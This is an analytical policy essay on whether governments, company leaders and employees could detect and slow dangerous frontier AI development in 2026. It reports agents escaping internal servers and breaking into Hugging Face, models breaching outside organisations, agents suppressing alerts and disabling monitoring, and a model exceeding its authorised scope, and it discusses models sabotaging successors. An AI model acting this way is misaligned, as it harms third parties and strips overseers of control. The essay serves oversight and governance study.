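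Lawmakers can't wait for all of this and still count on acting in time. If they waited until the end of 2027 to see whether the pace had doubled again, and then moved as fast as California did with SB 53, their rules would take effect around the end of 2028.

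## Whether people outside the companies would know in time

A law ready in time is useful only if officials know when to apply it. Suppose Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model within a day. If a company had already used the model internally for two months without telling anyone, the suspension would come two months late. A security agency with the power to take over the company's chips would have the same problem.

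Officials would need to know that the model existed and roughly what it could do. They would also need to know whether it was misaligned, which is harder to find out because even the company may not know.

### What outsiders can see

Most public information about a frontier model comes from its system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities and safeguards and reports its own tests of the model. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, so a model that only their own staff use may not have one.

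Outside testers often see a model somewhat before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that the US and UK governments' testing institutes and several private evaluators had tested its o3 model before release. It said they had received early versions as well as the final candidates. OpenAI also had outsiders test whether GPT-5 would deceive the people overseeing it. But a company arranges these tests because it is about to release a model, and it would have much less reason to do so if it planned to keep the model to itself.

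Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release is too late, because a misaligned model could tamper with its successor months earlier, while the company was still using the first model internally. The danger also depends on how the company runs the model, including whether its monitoring covers every use, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

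METR has come closer to seeing internal deployment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whatever the companies are releasing. But if it did so every six months, a company could go through most of a rapid transition between two reports.

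The European Commission can require companies to provide information, but it has to know what to ask about. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it is unclear how much the Commission could demand about a model that an American company keeps internal.

### How far behind the public was

Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR's November 5 report identified them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. By then, Model 2 had been finished for at least three months.

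A three-month delay is tolerable at today's pace of AI progress. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% in three months. In a rapid transition, the same delay could leave people outside the companies unaware of progress that would take years at today's pace.

As thezvi points out, an outsider who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That is much harder to argue when the unreleased internal models are included.

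Even a company's published risk report can give readers the wrong impression. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, the company's threshold for stronger protections. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement was defensible, but an official who relied on it would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

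### The Hugging Face timeline

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the best-documented case of how long it takes for an incident inside a company to become public. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that it used only internally. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the earlier events from a talk by OpenAI:

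| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent attacks an internal server that supplies software packages. It fails, but discovers that it can leave files there. |
| May 26 | Agents use the server to reach the internet indirectly. |
| June 26 | Agents take control of the server through a previously unknown flaw. |
| July 4 | The agents' activity overloads the server. OpenAI cancels the compromised credentials and fixes the flaw. |
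| July 11–13 | Agents get out through another flaw and break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has hacked it. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

The public therefore heard about the break-in five days after it began, and after ten days learned whose agents were behind it. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, emphasizes the second delay. But OpenAI itself apparently didn't know for most of those ten days. According to Willison, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them.

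The public was eight weeks behind, counting from the first indirect internet access in May. OpenAI knew by July 4 that agents had compromised its server, a week before they attacked anyone else. An outside expert told that day might have asked whether the agents had other ways out.

Other cases became public only after the Hugging Face revelations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. Those tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so some breaches may have gone undisclosed for over three months.

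Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was the victim and noticed the intrusion. If a model hid failed experiments or secretly altered its successor's training data, no other company would have an intrusion to notice. The ten-day delay is therefore a poor guide to how soon outsiders would hear about the failures that matter most in automated AI R&D.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company and can examine its unreleased models, tools and training. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

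Both companies had begun by December. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms are quite different. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic, as described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, with Apollo's at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe:

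| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance |
| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can remove material in a few fixed categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
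| Main limits | Customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who can't see them may not know which questions to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the program but says, rightly given these terms, that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

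Some of the work at OpenAI still goes well beyond testing finished models. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and its search will include failures that OpenAI's monitoring may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so they will do less to inform outsiders.

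According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Without that right, readers could take a report of no sabotage to mean that Apollo had checked everywhere.

Even when a company gives outside reviewers good access, its power to remove evidence from their reports remains a problem. In November, METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk at Anthropic but not most of its best evidence, because the company could remove any non-public information. Those conclusions may be enough to alarm a senator, but they would be much less useful to an official who had to go to court to defend an order suspending a model. Anthropic's newer terms for removing information are narrower, so METR's next reports should show whether outsiders get to see more.

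Evaluation also takes time. METR's 11-week investigation would have used over 40% of a six-month transition. Evaluators already inside the companies could work faster, but only if they can publish an urgent warning without waiting for a full report.

Anthropic compares its program to the way bank regulators station examiners inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and work for the government, so a bank can't remove them. An AI company can let an evaluator's contract expire, perhaps just as its models become most dangerous. Some evaluators are also less independent than others. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a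 company with which they have other significant business.

### Making companies report incidents

Mandatory reporting would still apply if a company lost interest in working with evaluators. Federal mandatory reporting is only a proposal, one of several that Congress was considering in December 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). California's SB 53 already requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

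The Hugging Face timeline suggests that the length of a reporting deadline matters less than which event triggers it. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20, so a 15-day limit would have run until August 4, two weeks after it told the public. If the July 4 server failure had been reportable, a 15-day limit would still have ended after the attack on Hugging Face, but a 72-hour limit would have required a report by July 7, four days before the attack.

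The server failure probably would not have counted under SB 53, which mainly covers incidents that injure or kill people, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A law meant to give early warning would have to include near misses, so officials would get many more reports. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An agency with five AI specialists might struggle to identify the important report among 80.

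Reporting rules also can't cover what a company has failed to notice. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. If so, oversight requires both embedded evaluators, who can look for incidents a company missed, and laws that can make the company report them.

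### Building capacity before deciding what to do

Governments also need people who can understand what they are told. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes that governments build this capacity now and postpone most decisions about how strictly to regulate. The proposal would give officials authority to collect information from developers, a secure way to share it with allies, and the ability to test models before release. It would also protect employees who report dangers and let regulators update legal definitions without a new statute.

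The argument for the proposal is that institutions take a long time to build. In the month after a warning, a government can't hire 200 specialists, get them security clearances and teach them how a company trains its models. Hiring them early wastes some public money if AI turns out to be manageable, but hiring them late may force the government to choose between a crude ban and doing nothing. People who expect a rapid transition and people who doubt it can both accept this argument, which makes the proposal easier to pass than Plan A.

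Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for reporting and voluntary security standards, but less so for mandatory testing if a company has to hold back a model while officials examine it. Flexible definitions could also help a future administration punish companies it dislikes.

The more serious objection is that waiting may remove some options. The untracked chips Barnett describes keep spreading and algorithms keep improving while the government hires its experts. Those experts might then recognize a dangerous model at once but be unable to stop others from building one. Winter and Bullock also assume that the benefits of very powerful AI will probably outweigh its risks, an assumption that campaigners for a halt reject. Their proposal is a good minimum, but it would have to include Barnett's preparations, such as tracking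 chips, to keep a halt possible.

### Whether secrets would last

Some people think the worry about secrecy is exaggerated. AI companies employ thousands of people who move between rivals, go to the same parties and talk to journalists. Information about Anthropic's Mythos model leaked. Competitors are often only months behind, so they can guess what the leader has from what they are about to build. Foreign spies are trying to infiltrate the companies, and the government has intelligence agencies.

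People outside the companies would probably learn the big facts. A company would struggle to hide for a year that AI was doing most of its research, especially if it suddenly stopped hiring. Even a rumor could lead a congressional committee to call the chief executive to testify.

But some outsiders learn secrets before others. Soviet spies told Moscow about the Manhattan Project years before Truman learned what it was for. Similarly, Chinese intelligence has strong reasons to break into American AI developers, while US law restricts how far American agencies can spy on American companies. The Chinese government might therefore learn of a breakthrough before Congress did, and it would be unlikely to pass on a warning about safety. A rival company that worked out what the leader had might also respond by speeding up its own work.

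Leaks are more likely to reveal a model's capabilities than its misalignment. An engineer can tell a reporter that a new model is astonishingly good at research, but if the model were secretly sabotaging its successor, hardly anyone would know enough to leak it. Automation would make leaks rarer by reducing the number of people who understand the work. In a six-month transition, even a secret kept for only three months would come out too late.

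### What would settle it

Companies could provide the most useful evidence, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing when each frontier model finished training, when staff began using it, and when evaluators and the government first heard of it. If officials usually heard within a week or two, the argument that companies would decide alone because outsiders learn too late would be much weaker. Journalists and researchers could also check the dates against earlier leaks. If leaks had already revealed most internal models and what they could do, that would strongly support the view that secrecy is short-lived.

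Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027. An unfavorable finding, published with enough evidence for others to judge it, would show that embedded evaluation can work under restrictive terms. A report of no problems would be harder to interpret, and its value would depend largely on what Apollo said it had been unable to check. A more demanding test would be to plant harmless signs of sabotage in a company's training records and see whether the evaluators find them and how many weeks they take.

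## Whether company leaders slow down when it costs them

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its best model has to choose between dealing with it and keeping its competitive position. Optimists about companies assume that at least some leaders would accept losing ground to competitors. Before 2026, this was mostly a guess about the leaders' character. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed work on their models several times, but Anthropic also weakened its written promise to pause.

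### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Imagine two equally advanced companies, each deciding whether to spend the next three months on safety or carry on as before. Each leader scores the possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | The rival slows down | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 1 |
| The company carries on | 3 | 2 |

Each leader's first choice is for both companies to slow down, because the risk falls and neither company loses its place. The worst result for a leader is to slow down alone, because the rival takes the customers and the careful company's work doesn't make the rival's model safer. If each leader expects the other to carry on, both carry on and score 2 instead of the 4 they would each get if both slowed down.

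With these scores, a leader should slow down if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. At exactly 50%, both choices average 2.5. Better information could therefore be enough to get both companies to slow down, such as confirmation from outside evaluators that each had stopped. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

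Suppose that being the only company to carry on is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could take the whole market. Carrying on is then one point better whatever the rival does, so proof that the rival has stopped no longer gives a company a reason to slow down. But a law that took two points from any company that carried on would make slowing down one point better either way.

Amodei seems to think the industry needs the penalty. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his argument that only a law can ensure wide compliance. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that when Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June 2026, there was no way to confirm that rivals had stopped and no body with the standing to call a halt. Anthropic promised to research verification systems, but Internet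 Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argued that the hard part is getting rivals, especially rival countries, to commit to them.

### How the size of the lead changes the choice

A six-week delay uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead and nearly half of a three-month lead. A company that is only one month ahead would end up two weeks behind.

In the first version of the example, a six-month lead might raise the score for slowing down alone from 1 to 3, because the company would lose some sales but keep its position. Slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. So a company leader who pauses with a large lead may be acting sensibly without being willing to sacrifice much.

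Real leads are smaller. Amodei wrote in November that frontier companies in the US are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A leading company also has to guess how far ahead it is, because its rivals keep their best models in-house for months. A company that is six months ahead may behave as though it were only one month ahead. Secrecy between companies therefore makes them less willing to slow down, as well as harder to oversee.

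### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

| What the company did | When | Trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release | February to June | The model's hacking ability | "A significant chunk" of its lead, according to Amodei |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence about Astra, its next flagship model | "Great cost and delays" to research |
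| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The same | Part of the same delays |
| OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release | From August 7 until early September | Evidence that Astra might reach the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework | A later launch |
| Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on August 31 | Concerns about control, after its models broke into three organizations | Delayed tests and training |
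| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | An agent got limited access to the internet | "Real competitive cost" |
| OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | The October launch |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident | "Very substantial", according to Amodei |

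### Pauses after an incident

After its agents got loose, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on July 20, the same day it found that they had probably attacked Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued during a longer pause in OpenAI's largest run.

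The safeguards also required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Unlike a two-week pause, this expense will continue for as long as the company keeps the monitoring.

Before it ended the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its restrictions on internet access and resumed training. The test was serious, but OpenAI both set it and decided that it had passed. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs,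 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic described its own suspensions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 2026. Neither company had much choice about stopping something. Continuing would have meant running agents that had just broken into other organizations' computers, which would have led to lawsuits and angry customers. The pauses therefore don't necessarily show that the companies are careful. They are good evidence that leaders will act on a visible failure, but a model that sabotages its successor might not cause a failure anyone can see.

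### Restraint before anything has gone wrong

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the only one in the table that came before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei later wrote that the company probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic also gave up revenue and publicity, but its staff could still use its best model for research.

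The same limit applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the model's October release. Withholding a product because of an alignment test is more impressive than withholding it after a break-in, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop using such a model to build the next one. In a transition driven by internal deployment, a company could cancel every launch without slowing the feedback loop.

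OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model as its own framework required, even though Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capability, the top level. This is a good example of a company following a rule that it wrote before it knew what the rule would cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company began releasing the model two days later. The delay lasted less than four weeks, from the first warning to the launch.

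Anthropic's November delay is the strongest case so far of a company choosing to slow down, because no incident forced it. The company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gains most of its abilities, so it could protect the new model against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capability researchers, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

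Tech Trenches, a skeptical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. It also notes that Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. When Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure in an essay a month later, the shares rose about 7%. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

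The prospectus makes the delay more believable, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. METR's team inside Anthropic might also be able to check the dates. The more serious problem is that the delay is only six weeks, about half the time METR needed to investigate how fast Anthropic's research was going. In the best case for company control, by comparison, the careful company uses five months of a six-month lead.

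### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its pledge to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The two-company example shows why Anthropic might not want to pause alone. But if American companies are usually only a few months apart, Anthropic could often say it had no significant lead, and the promise would then require nothing. It would bind the company mainly when the company had little to lose by keeping it.

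OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Since April 2025, the company has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce the adjustment. One careless rival's release could therefore allow both companies to relax their requirements, although neither would have to.

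Anthropic's November delay suggests that its leaders may be willing to do more than their policy requires. Outsiders can't rely on that willingness, because the leaders can easily withdraw it.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

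He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling capable ones. Today's models can, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
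3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second needs government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The third depends most on the US and Chinese governments, but President Trump refused to slow down and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

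Other company leaders were more supportive, including Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, companies would limit public access rather than research, which is the kind of restraint that matters least in a rapid transition.

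Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Leaving each company to judge its own models might work if all of them judged well, but the least careful company could undo the others' caution.

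The companies' next actions were mixed. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay and two more in November, then announced the pretraining delay. As an experiment, it also began waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic waits voluntarily. A sincere leader in the two-company example would be expected to behave this way, but an insincere one could do the same.

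OpenAI brought in its evaluators, and after Altman's endorsement it paused in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI responded by proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Google DeepMind seemed less restrained. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic's announcement, it had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

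Amodei hopes that good practices will spread as companies compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". OpenAI provided some evidence for this when it promised almost immediately to follow Anthropic in using embedded evaluators, but that promise required little sacrifice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that a company trying to lead this race also has to build powerful models quickly, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

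Amodei also wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If that is why Anthropic delayed its next model in November, the delay shows that a leader can learn from a rival's accident. It is weaker evidence of what the same leader would do without such an accident.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. When a restructuring set this up in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree often.

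Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This rule protects the company if the trust is badly run, but investors tired of costly delays might also use it.

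Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Hassabis answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Pichai answers to the board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google refused in 2021.

No public record shows any of these bodies stopping a training run or a release that the chief executive wanted. The nearest case is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with the directors, and did not cite a particular dangerous model. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

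A board can also overrule a chief executive who wants to slow down. Directors who thought Amodei had given up too much of Anthropic's lead could replace him with someone who would start training right away. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public mission against profit, but the law doesn't require them to choose caution. For now, restraint depends on the judgment of a few chief executives and on their boards not overruling them.

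### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to set up internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord also recommends steps similar to using embedded evaluators.

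The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Congress didn't pass it, and it sets no fine for a company that breaks it. Its controls and audits don't amount to a slowdown. In the two-company example, each company might learn a little more about its rival through the accord, but a company that doesn't slow down loses no points.

The accord could still be useful inside the companies. Once an auditor has warned a board committee in writing that a model is unsafe, the directors can't easily claim later that they didn't know. Shareholders could use the warning in a lawsuit, and a future Congress could use the accord as the first draft of a law. The lawsuit and the law would probably both come long after the company had decided what to do with the model.

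### What would show that leaders will give up a lead

So far no frontier developer has clearly let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety. A leading company would provide convincing evidence if it stopped using its best model for capability research, without an incident or a law forcing it to, and kept to that decision after a competitor moved ahead. Outside evaluators would have to confirm the dates and check that the work hadn't continued under another name.

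Anthropic's January deadline could provide an early test. If a rival launches a clearly better model before then, and Anthropic still waits because its security work isn't finished, the case for trusting company leaders will be much stronger. If Anthropic starts training on schedule while METR reports that the work is incomplete, the six weeks will look more like time Anthropic could easily spare. If the work is finished by January and no rival is ahead, the outcome won't show much either way.

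Longer waiting periods would also be informative. Anthropic wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and it could adopt that wait voluntarily before any law does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could then match it or use the time to catch up.

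## What alignment teams and employees can change

Even a chief executive who refuses to slow down AI development depends on employees to do the work, and some of them worry about its consequences. They can try to make the models safer as part of their jobs. They can also try to change their leaders' decisions by signing letters, refusing tasks, resigning or telling outsiders what they know.

### Ten people on the inside

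In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, considers an unpromising case in which a developer is in a great hurry and its leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but don't take misalignment seriously. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital and can't delay anything important. They keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to let them work than to fire them.

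Any measure they introduce therefore has to be quick and easy for everyone else to comply with. Suppose a safety check makes engineers wait two hours before starting an experiment. The engineers complain, and a manager removes it within a week. If the check instead runs in the background and only the ten of them have to deal with the results, hardly anyone has a reason to object.

Within those limits, they could make it less likely that the company's AI escapes or causes some other disaster. They could gather evidence of danger that might persuade leaders or governments to do more. They could also try to produce a model they trust to take over safety research. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, and he wants every major developer to have at least a few. Greenblatt's Plan D assumes much the same situation.

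Far more people who worry about misalignment would work outside such a company than inside it, so Shlegeris wants outsiders to develop methods that the ten can adopt with little effort. If the careless company clearly leads, he suggests that its more careful rivals might do more good by producing safety research it can use than by making their own models safer. If several companies are level, the ten should focus on preventing a disaster at their own company, because researchers elsewhere can do the work that benefits everyone.

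### Whether ten people would have that much influence

Several commenters on the post thought Shlegeris overrated such a team. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone, and in a complicated system a harmless-looking change can break something. But the commenter accepted that the ten people could probably monitor the company's internal models in the background.

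They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's total. A team of ten would be 1% of the staff in a company with 1,000 researchers, and the commenter expected it to get less than 1% of the computing power, perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value its work less. The reply was that some requests, such as monitoring how staff use AI, would be so obviously reasonable that managers would approve them anyway.

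This difference matters less than it seems, since the same commenter thought 0.3% was enough for useful work. The choice of people matters more. Ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much, and Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual "hustle and political savvy". A company that doesn't care about misalignment has little reason to look for such people. It might even stop hiring people who worry about misalignment if such employees keep causing it trouble.

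Leaders can block the gathering of evidence of danger more easily than any other part of the plan, because they can forbid staff to publish it. Kokotajlo described a milder version of this in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

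### The threat that brought back a chief executive

AI staff had their greatest influence so far in November 2023, when OpenAI employees reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned.

The threat worked because nearly everyone made it together and Microsoft had promised them jobs, where they could expect to continue similar work. An engineer who resigns alone may lose a salary and shares with little effect on the company, but the company may not survive if seven hundred people leave at once.

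Many of the staff thought the board had acted rashly and failed to explain itself, and the crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that would have made many of them rich. They weren't campaigning against safety, but the three directors who lost their seats were focused on long-term safety, according to Goldman. Staff can have great power over a company without using it to make AI safer, and any future board that wants to dismiss a popular chief executive over a dangerous model will remember what happened.

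### Departures and a fight over silence

OpenAI's long-term safety staff had much less success in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's "superalignment" team, resigned in May. The team worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, and one commenter on Shlegeris's post said the company had broken that promise.

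By August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI remained, by Kokotajlo's count. Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Goldman that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. The company had dissolved its superalignment team, but some of the remaining staff continued similar work on other teams. It had also set up a new safety and security committee.

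The departures may have weakened safety work at OpenAI, but some of the expertise went to other developers. Leike now works at Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also left that summer, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. But if the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful, moving safety researchers to a more careful one doesn't help much.

Kokotajlo did win a narrower fight. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign. The company dropped the demand after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. This was a much smaller concession than delaying a model would have been. That June, in an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", he and 12 other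 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

### Protests over military work

Staff have also won concessions on military work, but these haven't always lasted. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped that promise in 2025.

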